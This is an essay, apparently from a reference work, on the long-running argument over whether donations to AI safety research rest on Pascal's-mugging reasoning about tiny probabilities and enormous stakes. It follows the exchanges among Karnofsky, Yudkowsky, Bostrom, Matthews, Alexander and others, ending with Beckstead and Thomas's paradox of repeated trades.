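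Karnofsky also argued that assigning a claim a tiny probability is often harmless, because evidence can quickly change a person's mind. If somebody offers to generate a random number between 1 and 10<sup>100</sup>, at least one number must have a probability of 10<sup>−100</sup> or less. Yet if that number comes up, a listener will quickly believe it. He was right that a very low prior need not prevent people from changing their minds, and Kaas had used the acquaintance abroad to make a similar point. But to overcome such a prior, the evidence must be something people would rarely observe if the claim were false. People can invent a persuasive story about the end of the world whether or not the danger is real, so hearing one is much weaker evidence than seeing a face or reading a number.

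Karnofsky still believed that many readers of Less Wrong found the "even a chance" argument sufficient. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked who these readers were.

### The conversation of 2014

Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser continued the argument by email in early 2014 and published an edited version. Karnofsky stood by his 2011 post but said people had misread it as saying that extraordinarily good outcomes are extraordinarily unlikely, when he meant that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He had no idea how likely people were to settle the stars and was not willing to put the chance as low as one in 10<sup>10</sup>, but he did not accept that this forced him to donate to far-future causes.

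Karnofsky explained his position with the example of a dentist who knows nothing about Africa and wants to spend a week doing whatever work would help it most. He would tell the dentist to spend the week working as a dentist. Similarly, he thought a financial analyst with $10,000 to give and little time to investigate should choose the Against Malaria Foundation over MIRI, even if the analyst cared about future generations. Yudkowsky had understood Karnofsky to claim that the charity saving the most lives now was probably also the best one for the far future, and had considered that wildly unreasonable. He found the claim about what an uninformed donor should do "vastly more reasonable".

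Yudkowsky worried that Karnofsky's caution could turn into "epistemic despair". He recalled suspecting in 2009 that economists' plans for fighting the recession would do nothing or make matters worse, because their models were so poor. By 2014 he believed those plans had prevented another Great Depression, and that people with flawed theories had still pushed in the right direction. He thought AI safety researchers might do the same.

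Karnofsky answered that he would never have told the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to do nothing. He said that if somebody had put Yudkowsky in charge of it in 2009, Yudkowsky should have handed it back to its chairman, Ben Bernanke, who knew more. This advice is sensible when such a person exists, but Yudkowsky thought that hardly anyone was even trying to make advanced AI safe. Karnofsky had several times found a problem that seemed neglected, then learned that capable people were already working on a better version of it under another name. He suspected that this might also be true of AI, perhaps at Google or the Defense Department, but said it would not justify doing nothing.

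He also compared MIRI's case to a get-rich-quick scheme, which a sensible person can reject without finding the mistake in it. The action MIRI recommended was extremely exciting to an altruist, and it directly benefited the people recommending it. Muehlhauser conceded that outsiders had little reason to believe MIRI. Most would ask whether accomplished academics agreed with MIRI and whether it submitted its arguments to peer review, and the answers were mostly no. Yudkowsky had a low opinion of academia, so he thought endorsements mattered less. He thought the arguments themselves could persuade a reasonable reader.

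By this point they disagreed less than their followers did. Karnofsky expected the best giving opportunity to look more like MIRI than like the malaria charity. But he did not yet know which unusual organization to pick, and he thought giving to the malaria charity was better than picking one at random. He thought it highly likely that he would end up supporting MIRI "or something at least as weird".

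### Karnofsky changes his mind

In August 2015, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* endorsed preparing for the danger. GiveWell's staff had asked senior computer scientists for arguments against preparing and found most of the answers unconvincing. They still considered the situation extremely uncertain, but wrote that this uncertainty, combined with a plausible risk and extremely large stakes, favored preparation. In 2010 Karnofsky had treated a similar uncertainty as a reason not to give. He now thought the danger was plausible, so the new position did not depend on the argument that any chance of disaster, however small, is enough to justify acting.

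Some people in the earlier dispute had also changed roles. Amodei and Steinhardt, who had not believed the figure of eight lives per dollar in 2011, were now advising on the subject, and Muehlhauser had become a research analyst at GiveWell. MIRI's budget had grown to about $1 million a year, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had given $10 million for research on AI risks through another organization, the Future of Life Institute.

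In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) listed the importance of AI risk as one of the three. He had originally guessed that experts had strong reasons for not worrying but hadn't bothered to explain them, and the distinction between tools and agents had seemed a likely one. He changed his mind as he got to know researchers in the field, saw how people received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. This removed a reason for thinking the danger was unlikely, though the stakes were no larger than they had been in 2010.

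A longer version of the essay, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, shows that he had also reconsidered how much weight to give metrics and "feedback loops", the regular tests of progress that he had criticized the institute in 2012 for avoiding. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he helped found, now called Coefficient Giving, later funded MIRI.

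## 2013: Yudkowsky's reply that the case does not rest on small probabilities

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer to the Pascal's mugging charge in the spring of 2013, in comments on Kaas's post and in two posts of his own. He rejected every argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge payoff. He said the case for Friendly AI did not need such an argument because the work had a reasonable chance of saving the world. In 2009, *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* had defended cryonics similarly, without mentioning donors.

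The exchange began when Karnofsky said that many readers of Less Wrong thought a Pascal's mugging argument was enough to show that a charity was outstanding. Yudkowsky answered that people worried about existential risk should not argue this way. He said that some projects have at least a medium chance of preventing extinction, so donors who can move their money freely should prefer those to a long shot. He also thought that anyone who says the probability can be as small as you like has stopped caring about the evidence. He saw this as the real trouble with Pascal's wager, which people could use to end a discussion about whether God was likely to exist.

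### The promise to disown Salamon's talk

A critic posting as private_messaging cited Salamon's 2009 talk as an example of what Karnofsky meant, and said it combined a 1-in-2,000 chance with seven billion lives. Before watching the video, Yudkowsky promised to renounce the talk on MIRI's behalf if it argued for no more than a 1-in-2,000 chance that Friendly AI would save the world. He said that he did not take on long-term projects with such poor odds, and that if every existing project had them, somebody ought to start a better one.

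The slides gave 7%, and Yudkowsky could not find 1 in 2,000 anywhere. He didn't necessarily agree with the 7%, but he judged it "not a case of Pascal's Wager on its face", because sane people start internet companies at such odds. He was suspicious of how moderate Salamon's probabilities were. An 80% chance that anybody ever builds AI seemed low to him, and a 20% chance that people would survive AI without safeguards seemed generous.

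The critic then admitted that the 1 in 2,000 came from the 2011 fundraising thread, where a commenter had estimated the effect of doubling the institute's budget for a year. The 1 in 2,000 and the 7% express the same estimate. If $65 million buys a 7% chance of saving the world, then $500,000, or 1/130 of the money, buys a chance of about 1 in 1,900. The critic had mistaken the chance from one year's share of the effort for the chance from the whole effort.

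### Why each dollar gets a tiny share

A reader of Yudkowsky's *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013) asked whether he would object to this argument for giving MIRI $100: MIRI has a fair chance of reducing existential risk, and although the $100 adds only a tiny amount to that chance, that amount multiplied by the stakes justifies the gift.

Yudkowsky did not object and added an explanation to the post. His rule against multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts applied to whole projects. In any large effort that either succeeds or fails, he wrote, each added dollar unavoidably adds very little to the chance of success. He said the case would be a Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and somebody used the size of the payoff to stop further discussion.

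Looking both ways before crossing the road is a more familiar case. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a later post on the EA Forum, estimates that failing to look adds about an eight-in-a-million risk of injury each time. A person who ignored every risk that small would never look. But someone who crossed once a day for 80 years without looking would cross about 29,000 times and have roughly a one-in-five chance of being injured. If looking both ways makes sense as a lifelong habit, it also makes sense on any single crossing.

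This argument defends a small gift only if the whole effort has a reasonable chance of success, so it depends on what counts as the whole effort. A donor might think AI safety research has a 5% chance of preventing disaster, but that MIRI, one small group in the field, has a far smaller chance of being the reason. Yudkowsky considered this "a wrongheaded attempt at modesty". He wrote that if Friendly AI has a serious chance of saving the world and hardly anyone is working on it, people should put more effort into it. That is a good argument for funding the field, but a donor could accept it and still look for a better group than MIRI.

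### How small is too small

Yudkowsky gave different thresholds for different decisions. He opened the post by predicting that people who build their lives around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a great reward will fail. He used the same probability for dangers, arguing that a person who panics at every possible catastrophe with a 0.01% chance will find dozens of them and have no time left for a more likely one. The 1 in 2,000 figure in the comment thread was his limit for starting a long-term project, although he would sometimes avoid an action with a danger that small.

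In the comments on the post, he said he was usually fine with ignoring a one-time probability of 0.1%. He thought 10% was much too high to ignore in a major strategic decision, but he would be uncomfortable building his life around a 10% chance. If an asteroid had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity and nobody was doing anything about it, he would keep working on Friendly AI and be "screaming pretty loudly about the asteroid on the side". Since he had built his life around Friendly AI, he presumably thought its chances were better than Salamon's 7%.

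Yudkowsky left the range between 0.1% and 10% unclear. In 2016 Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, explained that Yudkowsky had meant to separate probabilities one can ignore in practice, like that of winning a lottery, from those that matter for strategy, such as 1% or 10%. Soares felt comfortable putting MIRI's odds above 1%.

These thresholds are stricter than expected value requires, even for a donor who counts only people now alive. At $1,600 per life, GiveWell's figure for mosquito nets at the time, $65 million would save about 40,000 people. Spending the same money on an effort to save seven billion people saves more lives in expectation if the chance of success is above roughly 1 in 170,000. A donor who maximized expected value would therefore support the effort at 1 in 50,000, but Yudkowsky would not.

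He defended the gap on practical grounds. If a project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, he wrote, some other project should have a better chance of an equally large effect. He listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, brain-computer interfaces and the enhancement of human intelligence as developments that might matter as much as AI. If no better project exists, this defense fails and a donor has to choose between a threshold and expected value. Yudkowsky's only advice for that case was to start a better project or fund someone who would.

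### Szilard, Rabi and Fermi

The post's main example is from the history of the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, wanted his colleague Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously. The physicist Isidor Rabi told Szilard that Fermi's response was "Nuts!", and Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, which would perhaps allow a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and compared it to a patient with pneumonia hearing those odds from a doctor.

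Yudkowsky thought Fermi should never have said ten percent, because known physics suggested that a chain reaction would work. He did not take the story as showing the value of multiplying a low probability by a high impact, though it seems to. Nobody had seen a chain reaction yet, but nobody would have expected to, even if one was possible. Yudkowsky suspected that Fermi was playing the sober skeptic and had made the number up. If Fermi had foreseen Rabi's answer, he might have said one percent, one in ten thousand, or whatever would end the conversation.

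Yudkowsky's title refers to people who correct only one of two mistakes. Someone who underestimates the chance of unusual events but also acts on very small chances may still respond to a real danger, because the two habits roughly cancel. If they then learn to ignore small chances without correcting their underestimates, the result is worse than before. Anyone who refuses to act on tiny probabilities therefore has to be careful about how they arrive at one. Yudkowsky warned against long lists of things that must all go right, a complaint he also made about estimates for cryonics. He also warned against dismissing someone as one of the "people who think the fate of the world depends on them", since Szilard was one too. He rejected any rule of reasoning that would doom the planet if the danger turned out to be real.

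Commenters thought Yudkowsky was unfair to Fermi. One quoted Herbert Anderson, Fermi's young laboratory partner, who said that nothing known at the time guaranteed that splitting uranium would release neutrons, and that somebody had to measure it. Another pointed out that only three suitable isotopes (varieties of an element with different atomic weights) had survived in nature, and that just one, uranium-235, would work in a bomb. If its properties had been slightly different, the skeptics would have been right. Others mentioned fusion power, which people had been calling 30 years away since the middle of the 20th century.

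Fermi had already proposed to Anderson that they look for the neutrons, so his low estimate did not stop him from doing the work. The experiment could quickly move that estimate from ten percent to near zero or near 100 percent. In 2013 a donor to AI safety had no comparable experiment to fund, and neither the donor nor a skeptic could expect to find out soon who was right.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. He expected it to work as the engineer Eric Drexler had predicted, because known physics implied that it should. Later that year Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, observed that nobody had found a decisive physical argument against the idea, but that progress was far behind Drexler's schedule. Known physics may reliably indicate what is possible without indicating when it will happen. Timing matters to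 donors because safety work done decades too early may be of no use to later researchers.

### "Pascal's Muggle"

In May 2013 Yudkowsky returned to the original puzzle in *Pascal's Muggle*. A stranger offers to save a googolplex (10<sup>10<sup>100</sup></sup>) of lives for five dollars. The victim applies Hanson's leverage penalty, puts the chance of being able to help that many people at one in a googolplex, and refuses. The stranger then tears open the sky to reveal himself at a control panel in another universe, but the victim still refuses.

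The victim's reasoning is consistent. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim, so overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes more than a googol bits. Yudkowsky assumed that the brain takes in about a million bits per second from the eyes, or roughly 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits in a century, so no experience could convince the victim. A few days later, a colleague brings the victim a simple set of equations that fits all the data on dark energy. The victim rejects them because, if they were true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, and people alive today would therefore affect too many lives.

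The penalty does not have to produce such stubborn behavior. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely to appear if the stranger is telling the truth. The victim multiplies the tiny prior by a billion, and the enormous number of lives at stake cancels the penalty, so paying five dollars saves a billion lives in expectation. The figure would be the same if the stranger had offered to save far more people, because it depends only on the strength of the evidence. Yudkowsky found this more sensible but "a bit suspicious", since the victim hands over the money while still almost certain that the stranger is lying. He thought he would instead conclude that his prior had been wrong and start again, but only if the stranger really opened the sky, not if he were just asked to imagine it.

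The penalty is much less of a problem for claims about humanity's future. Yudkowsky supposed that the galaxies within reach could support 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life, and that about 10<sup>11</sup> people have lived on Earth so far. The prior probability of being one of the few people on whom all those lives depend is then around 10<sup>−68</sup>. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which a person can get by looking around the room, because beings in a settled galaxy would rarely see anything like it. By the same arithmetic, a charity that claims to protect 10<sup>30</sup> future people needs about 100 bits.

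Commenting on Kaas's post, Yudkowsky had written that a charity affecting 10<sup>50</sup> lives would need "just 166 bits" of evidence. Another commenter was surprised by the word "just", since 166 independent bits is a lot to expect from a novel argument. Yudkowsky admitted that the word was strange, but said he had meant that this much evidence was within reach, whereas no one could ever collect enough to believe in 3^^^3 lives. He added that somebody who takes a prior of 10<sup>−50</sup> literally should also take the evidence literally, and not discount it because people are often deluded.

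Almost all of this evidence shows only that a person lives on Earth before space is settled. That removes most of the leverage penalty, and with it the argument that nobody could be in a position to matter so much, but it doesn't support any particular charity. Yudkowsky considered a donor who might be one of 10,000 people who contribute a major amount to a project that saves the galaxies. Narrowing 100 billion people to 10,000 takes another factor of ten million, or 23 bits, and he suggested that the memory of clicking a donation button could supply them. But remembering a donation does not show that the charity will save anyone. He wrote in the same post that applying its lessons to real charities was "probably a bad idea".

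Yudkowsky could find nothing better than a leverage penalty combined with the older penalty for complexity. Under the leverage penalty alone, the stranger's offer would be worth one life for five dollars, and every larger number he might name would add the same value again, making the total infinite. Adding the complexity penalty should make the sum converge. Yudkowsky first called the problem "semi-open", then changed this to "wide-open". People were still debating it years later, when a post criticizing the penalty prompted *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence*.

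Yudkowsky also regretted having invented the term "Pascal's Mugging". He complained that people now used it for the feeling of being mugged when a charity mentions high stakes, whether or not the probability is supposed to be low. He had meant it for payoffs of at least 10<sup>10<sup>100</sup></sup> or so. By that standard, no appeal from a charity concerned with the known universe could be a case of Pascal's mugging. But the stricter definition doesn't answer the critics' question of whether donors had good reason to believe the probabilities.

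### The missing estimate

Private_messaging objected most strongly to Salamon's estimate of a 30% chance that current work would be what saved people. The critic argued that for a donation to MIRI to have a 7% chance of saving the world, the donor would have to be 30% sure of having picked an organization that humanity would survive only with. The critic doubted that even Peter Thiel was that confident, since he gave MIRI only a small fraction of his income.

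Yudkowsky replied that the 30% was one probability in a chain and accused the critic of willful misrepresentation. He was right about the chain, because Salamon's figure assumes that people build safeguards. The figure also covered all current work, while the critic applied it to a single organization. But 30% is harder to defend for one organization, and a donor to MIRI needs a figure for MIRI.

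Yudkowsky thought 30% was arguably too low. He expected that even if MIRI collapsed and somebody else succeeded, MIRI would have played some part, because hardly anyone before it had thought of the problem as something to work on. The critic answered that MIRI must make the difference between survival and extinction, not just play some part in success. Suppose MIRI influences 80% of the successful efforts, but nine in ten of those would have succeeded anyway. MIRI is then decisive in only 8% of the successful efforts, and Salamon's 7% falls to about 2%. That would still be a large chance, but nobody in the thread had evidence for 8%, 30% or any other figure.

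Later in 2013 a reader asked Yudkowsky and his colleagues for their own estimate, in the thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* Yudkowsky said he was judging by the apparent fact that nobody else was doing the work. He said it is hard to add to the pull on a rope when many people are already pulling, but this was "not a well-tugged rope". He also saw no reason to expect research to be difficult just because it was important. A commenter, Furcas, replied that progress was likely but success was not. Furcas argued that MIRI had only one chance to get Friendly AI right and was racing people with an easier problem, so being 80% finished would not help if everyone died first.

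When pressed for a number, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know how to estimate "heroic probabilities". He pointed out that he had already done things people would have called impossible, such as writing a hugely popular Harry Potter story and using it to recruit mathematics olympiad winners. He thought donors could compare projects by how plausibly each would lead to a good outcome, without assigning any of them an absolute probability.

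Such a comparison may be enough to choose between two AI safety groups, but it cannot support his reply to the Pascal's mugging charge. The better group might still have only a small chance of success, and he had promised to disown any argument that depended on a small chance. To keep that promise, he needed some reason to think the chance was above 1 in 2,000. Salamon told him in the same thread that people deciding among several approaches to AI risk did need estimates of their chances of success. Shulman added that overconfidence is common among entrepreneurs, including those who fail, so Yudkowsky's confidence was weak evidence that he would succeed.

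Shulman thought MIRI had reduced existential risk, but by less than ten percentage points, and that "medium" greatly overstated its chance of making the difference. He did not think it needed a medium probability, and compared it with other things that governments and donors pay for. Most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine will not invent one, and most spending on arms control will not prevent a nuclear war. He also calculated that, at the price people had paid for the asteroid surveys Kaas had used as an example, a 10% reduction in existential risk would be worth trillions of dollars.

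His comparison implies a very low bar. Spending $100 million to deal with a risk of one in a million per century is the same rate as spending $1 million to deal with a risk of one in 100 million. MIRI's yearly budget was around $1 million by 2015, so a year's work would be as good value as the asteroid survey if it lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 100 million.

But astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth, and a survey is very unlikely to cause an impact. No one could measure a change of one in 100 million in the risk from AI, or tell whether it was an increase or a decrease. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to Less Wrong, argued in the thread that research on Friendly AI might help other people build dangerous AI sooner. He said a low chance of success was therefore not enough to justify the work, even for someone willing to multiply small probabilities. Yudkowsky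 doubted that MIRI's work would do more harm than good, and thought results that might speed up AI should mostly stay private. Wei Dai replied that every AI researcher believes the same about their own work.

### What future galaxies add

Private_messaging also argued that the important probability is the one in the donor's mind, so what a speaker says about the probability may not matter. Suppose somebody announces a 50% chance, based mostly on ignorance, that 10<sup>30</sup> people will die unless he gets a lot of money. The listeners do not believe the 50%, but they pay anyway, because even a much smaller chance of so many deaths seems worth preventing. The speaker has not mentioned a small probability and can honestly deny relying on one.

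At least some readers thought this way. Furcas, for example, gave MIRI a low chance of success and wrote that if multiplying that chance by the value of Friendly AI was not allowed, "I honestly don't see why I should donate to MIRI." Another supporter put MIRI's chance at about 10% and gave money to increase it, which is the kind of reason Yudkowsky accepted. Nobody counted how many donors reasoned each way.

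The example depends on the 10<sup>30</sup> people. A listener who puts the danger at one in a billion would still expect 10<sup>21</sup> deaths, far more than the population of the Earth. With seven billion lives at stake, the same listener would expect seven deaths, and the decision to give would depend on how much money the speaker asked for. Salamon counted only the living in her arithmetic, which gave donors some protection because her conclusion would fail if they judged the probability to be low enough.

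Yudkowsky disliked that decision. In the comment where he promised to disown the talk, he called seven billion "a stupidly low number", because he thought "the value of future galaxies" made existential risk matter more than every other cause. He suspected that someone had picked both low numbers, perhaps unconsciously, to make the lives saved per dollar look reasonable. He preferred to measure projects by how much they raised the probability of an "OK outcome", in which a happy civilization spreads through the galaxies.

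This measure works well for choosing between two existential risk charities, and it makes the size of the stakes irrelevant. If one charity raises the chance of a good outcome twice as much per dollar as the other, it is twice as good whether the future holds seven billion people or 10<sup>30</sup>. The stakes matter again when a donor compares either charity with mosquito nets. At a 7% chance of success for $65 million, AI safety research easily beats nets on present lives alone. Below about 1 in 170,000, nets are better unless the donor also counts future lives across the galaxies, in which case AI safety research wins at almost any probability above zero. The donor's only reason to stop would then be Yudkowsky's thresholds, which he had set by practical judgment.

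## 2013–2022: The charge spreads to effective altruism, and philosophers test the principle behind it

In 2013, Yudkowsky disowned every argument from tiny probabilities, and Bostrom published one that fits the Pascal's mugging charge almost perfectly. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* compared safety with saving lives today, whereas his 2003 paper had compared it with speed. The new paper also put a value on reductions in risk far too small for anyone to detect.

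### Bostrom's figures

Bostrom's cautious case assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth and that one billion people live on it at any time for the billion years or so that it stays habitable. That gives 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a century each, the figure Muehlhauser had quoted to Karnofsky in 2012. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> = 10<sup>−8</sup>) therefore saves 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, which matches Bostrom's figure of 100 million.

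In the larger case, people settle other solar systems and learn to run human minds on computers. Bostrom put the number of possible future lives at 10<sup>52</sup>, then assumed only a 1% chance that this was right, which leaves 10<sup>50</sup> expected lives. He considered lowering the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> = 10<sup>−20</sup>, which would save 10<sup>30</sup> expected lives. Bostrom wrote that the reduction was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10<sup>20</sup> lives, but his premises support a figure ten billion times larger.

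The slip doesn't change his conclusion, which is a reason to be wary of the method. Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar would have stopped favoring AI safety if it were 8,000 times too high, so a skeptic could look for errors of that size, but nobody can look for an error large enough to overturn Bostrom's second calculation. A chance of 10<sup>−20</sup> is about 1,000 times smaller than the chance of winning the Powerball jackpot twice in a row.

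Bostrom was comparing causes and did not claim that any particular donation would lower the risk by 10<sup>−20</sup>. Others soon applied his numbers to donations.

### The Vox article

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can. GiveWell helped start it, and members at first gave mostly to charities that fight poverty and disease. By 2015 many also worried about AI. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox who shared the movement's aims, attended its conference that summer on Google's campus in California. His worried article about it, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015, reposted by NextBillion), appeared in August.

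He had met people who thought world poverty was "a rounding error" compared with the danger from AI. Boing Boing (2015) reprinted his account of their arithmetic. About 108 billion people have ever lived. If humanity lasts another 50 million years at current trends, about 3 quadrillion people will have lived, and those born so far will be 0.0036% of them. Settling other stars would make that share even smaller.

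Matthews doubted that anybody knew how to reduce the danger. According to the excerpts in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), people commonly answered that even a tiny chance of reducing it mattered more than global poverty, because 10<sup>52</sup> future people were at stake. He replied with a story about a wizard who says that humanity will die out unless you give him $10 for a spell. If you think there is a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance that he is telling the truth, and you count 10<sup>52</sup> future lives, then the expected number of lives saved by your $10 is 10<sup>32</sup>. Matthews called this Pascal's mugging and thought it a serious problem for anyone who would put preventing extinction ahead of every other cause.

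He also objected that people were making the probabilities up. Giving $1,000 to MIRI might lower the chance of extinction by 10<sup>−17</sup>, which would save 10<sup>35</sup> lives. But the true figure might have dozens more zeros after the decimal point, in which case the gift would save a minute fraction of one life. He didn't believe anyone could tell which figure was right, and he thought the argument for giving depended on knowing.

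Uncertainty between the two figures doesn't defeat the case for giving if the donor reasons by expected value. If the figures are equally likely, their average is about 5 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, however many zeros the smaller one has, and the gift still saves an expected 5 × 10<sup>34</sup> lives. The larger figure dominates the average, so adding more small ones barely changes the result. A donor who rejects this conclusion has to show that even the larger figure is very unlikely, or that the gift might do as much harm as good. Matthews himself raised the possibility of harm when he wrote that work on AI risk might consist mostly of more AI research, which could bring the disaster closer.

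### Alexander, MIRI and Carey reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, responded on August 12 in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He agreed that the argument from minute probabilities was shaky and said that people concerned about AI did not depend on it or use it very often, but he still defended it to a limited extent.

Alexander counted the zeros in the smaller of Matthews's two figures and got 10<sup>−66</sup>. To show how small that is, he imagined a researcher about to start up an unfriendly superintelligence. A tornado carries the researcher off, a meteorite strikes him in midair, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper falls on his face, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election. He has a winning Powerball ticket in his pocket, his second in two weeks. Alexander multiplied rough odds for each event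 and got 10<sup>−65</sup>. If Matthews's figure were right, a donation to AI safety would be ten times less likely to work than all of these events would be to happen together.

Alexander overstated his case when he wrote that nothing is ever 10<sup>−66</sup>. Any particular order of a well-shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 10<sup>−68</sup>, and every shuffle produces one such order. That probability can be calculated because a deck has a known number of equally likely orders. Nobody has a comparable basis for calculating the probability that a donation will work, and Alexander was right that Matthews had typed zeros until the number matched his intuition.

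Alexander preferred rough but believable estimates. 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice to effective altruists, estimated that a typical doctor adds about four years of healthy life to patients each year. The same doctor could add 300 by giving a tenth of a $150,000 salary to good charities. Even if the first number were fifty times too low, the donations would still do more. He thought the case for reducing existential risk was similar, because a critic would need very implausible numbers to defeat it.

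That is true if one counts 10<sup>52</sup> future lives, but much less clear if one counts only people alive today. At GiveWell's 2013 figure of $1,600 per life, $1,000 spent on mosquito nets saves about 0.6 lives. With seven billion people alive, the same gift to AI safety saves more lives on average only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one part in 11 billion. A reasonable person could put the effect of $1,000 at ten times that threshold or a tenth of it. Alexander gave less than a third of his donations to work on existential risk, a limit he said he couldn't justify and called a "sanity-preserving exception".

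MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) answered Matthews more directly. It called disaster likely if nobody worked to prevent it, based the case for donations on that likelihood, and said that MIRI would turn to other problems if it thought the risk was very low. It also said that people who disagreed about AI should give elsewhere, and that nobody should give "just in case". MIRI compared a donation to the money a parent saves each month for a child's education, where no single $100 decides the child's future but each is more than a lottery ticket.

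The comparison makes the gift sound safer than it is. A partly filled college fund still pays for some education, but safety research that falls short may save nobody. MIRI answered that other groups could build on its early results. That could happen, but then the value of the gift depends on what those groups do.

Bostrom had added to the confusion by saying on a panel at the conference that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk. Matthews took him to mean that the danger was speculative. Bostrom later told MIRI that he had meant the chance that any one person in the audience would save the world, and he compared working on AI risk to volunteering in a presidential campaign. The misunderstanding again came from failing to separate a whole effort from one person's share of it, a distinction Yudkowsky had drawn in 2013.

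In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Ryan Carey pointed out that Matthews had given reasons for being unsure whether AI safety research would work, but none for thinking its chance was below one in a hundred. Carey said that someone who is merely unsure should guess "somewhere closer to 50%". That guess is too high, because success in AI safety needs several uncertain things to all go right. Kruel had complained in 2012 about people who call a conjecture 50% likely because nobody can say whether it is true.

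In the comments, someone asked for evidence that people had a credible chance of changing the outcome. Carey called this the harder question. He listed some theoretical results, millions of dollars in donations, a popular book, the support of dozens of AI experts and meetings with officials in Britain and Germany, but admitted that none of it yet showed how to build a friendly AI. Another commenter, who had been at the conference, agreed with Matthews on one point, that people there "definitely used this reasoning", and Carey thought they should probably stop.

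### Thresholds and votes

Almost nobody in this exchange wanted to defend paying the wizard, but no one had offered a rule for refusing him. The obvious rule is to ignore any probability below some threshold, which Yudkowsky had more or less done in 2013 as a matter of practical judgment.

The EA Forum's entry on *Pascal's Mugging* gives a reason why a fixed probability threshold fails. A century has about 52.6 million minutes, so a 1 in 100 risk of extinction per century is a risk of about 1 in 5.26 billion per minute. Somebody who ignores every risk below one in a billion will take this one seriously when thinking about the century and dismiss it when thinking about any minute of it, even though the danger is the same and they can choose either description at will.

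Gregory Lewis, who made the point about looking both ways before crossing the road, suggested a more forgiving rule. Nobody should dismiss a risk as Pascal's mugging if it comes to at least one in a million on some reasonable way of dividing it up. He drew his examples from ordinary safety work. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and a twin-engine airliner can land on the remaining engine. Pilots still practice for the failure repeatedly and plan their response before each takeoff. Any single practice session probably prevents almost nothing, but people admire pilots for practicing and don't call them victims of Pascal's mugging.

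Voting is his example of a small share in a collective effort. By a common rule of thumb, the chance that one vote decides an election with N voters is between 1/N and 10/N. In a close race with 100 million voters, that is about one in ten million. If the better government is worth, say, $100 to each of 300 million people, or $30 billion in total, one vote is worth $3,000 to the country in expectation, which is enough to justify an hour in line. A citizen who ignored every chance below one in a million could not use this reasoning to justify voting in a large country.

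One of Lewis's readers observed that the expected value of a vote doesn't depend on the size of the country. If the electorate grows a thousandfold, each vote is a thousand times less likely to decide the result but affects a thousand times as many people. This reader would call a probability Pascalian if it had no solid evidence behind it, whatever its size. Karnofsky had used the term in much the same way in 2010.

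Beckstead had compared donating to voting that year, and Robert Wiblin, a speaker at the 2015 conference, put a campaign volunteer's chance of swinging a presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. These arguments all defend acting on a small marginal probability, provided the whole effort has a reasonable chance of success. A voter can work out their chance of deciding an election from the polls and the size of the electorate. A donor to AI safety knows the size of the gift, and perhaps the field's budget, but has to guess the chance that the field succeeds. The gift easily passes Lewis's test if that chance is 1%, but if it is one in ten billion, no way of dividing up the work will bring it above one in a million.

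### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead examined the principle behind the charge in a chapter of his 2013 doctoral thesis. He and the philosopher Teruji Thomas turned the chapter into a paper, *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, which circulated from 2020 and appeared in a journal in 2023. They concluded that no consistent policy on small probabilities avoids absurd results (Beckstead and Thomas 2023).

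In their story, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket worth ten years, which works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, then 1,000 years with probability 0.999<sup>3</sup>. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by a tenth of a percent. You make 50,000 trades in an hour.

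| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10<sup>100</sup> | about 90% |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | about 37% |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

You die that night, as was likely. Yet it is hard to say which trade you should have refused, since each one multiplied the expected number of years by 9.99.

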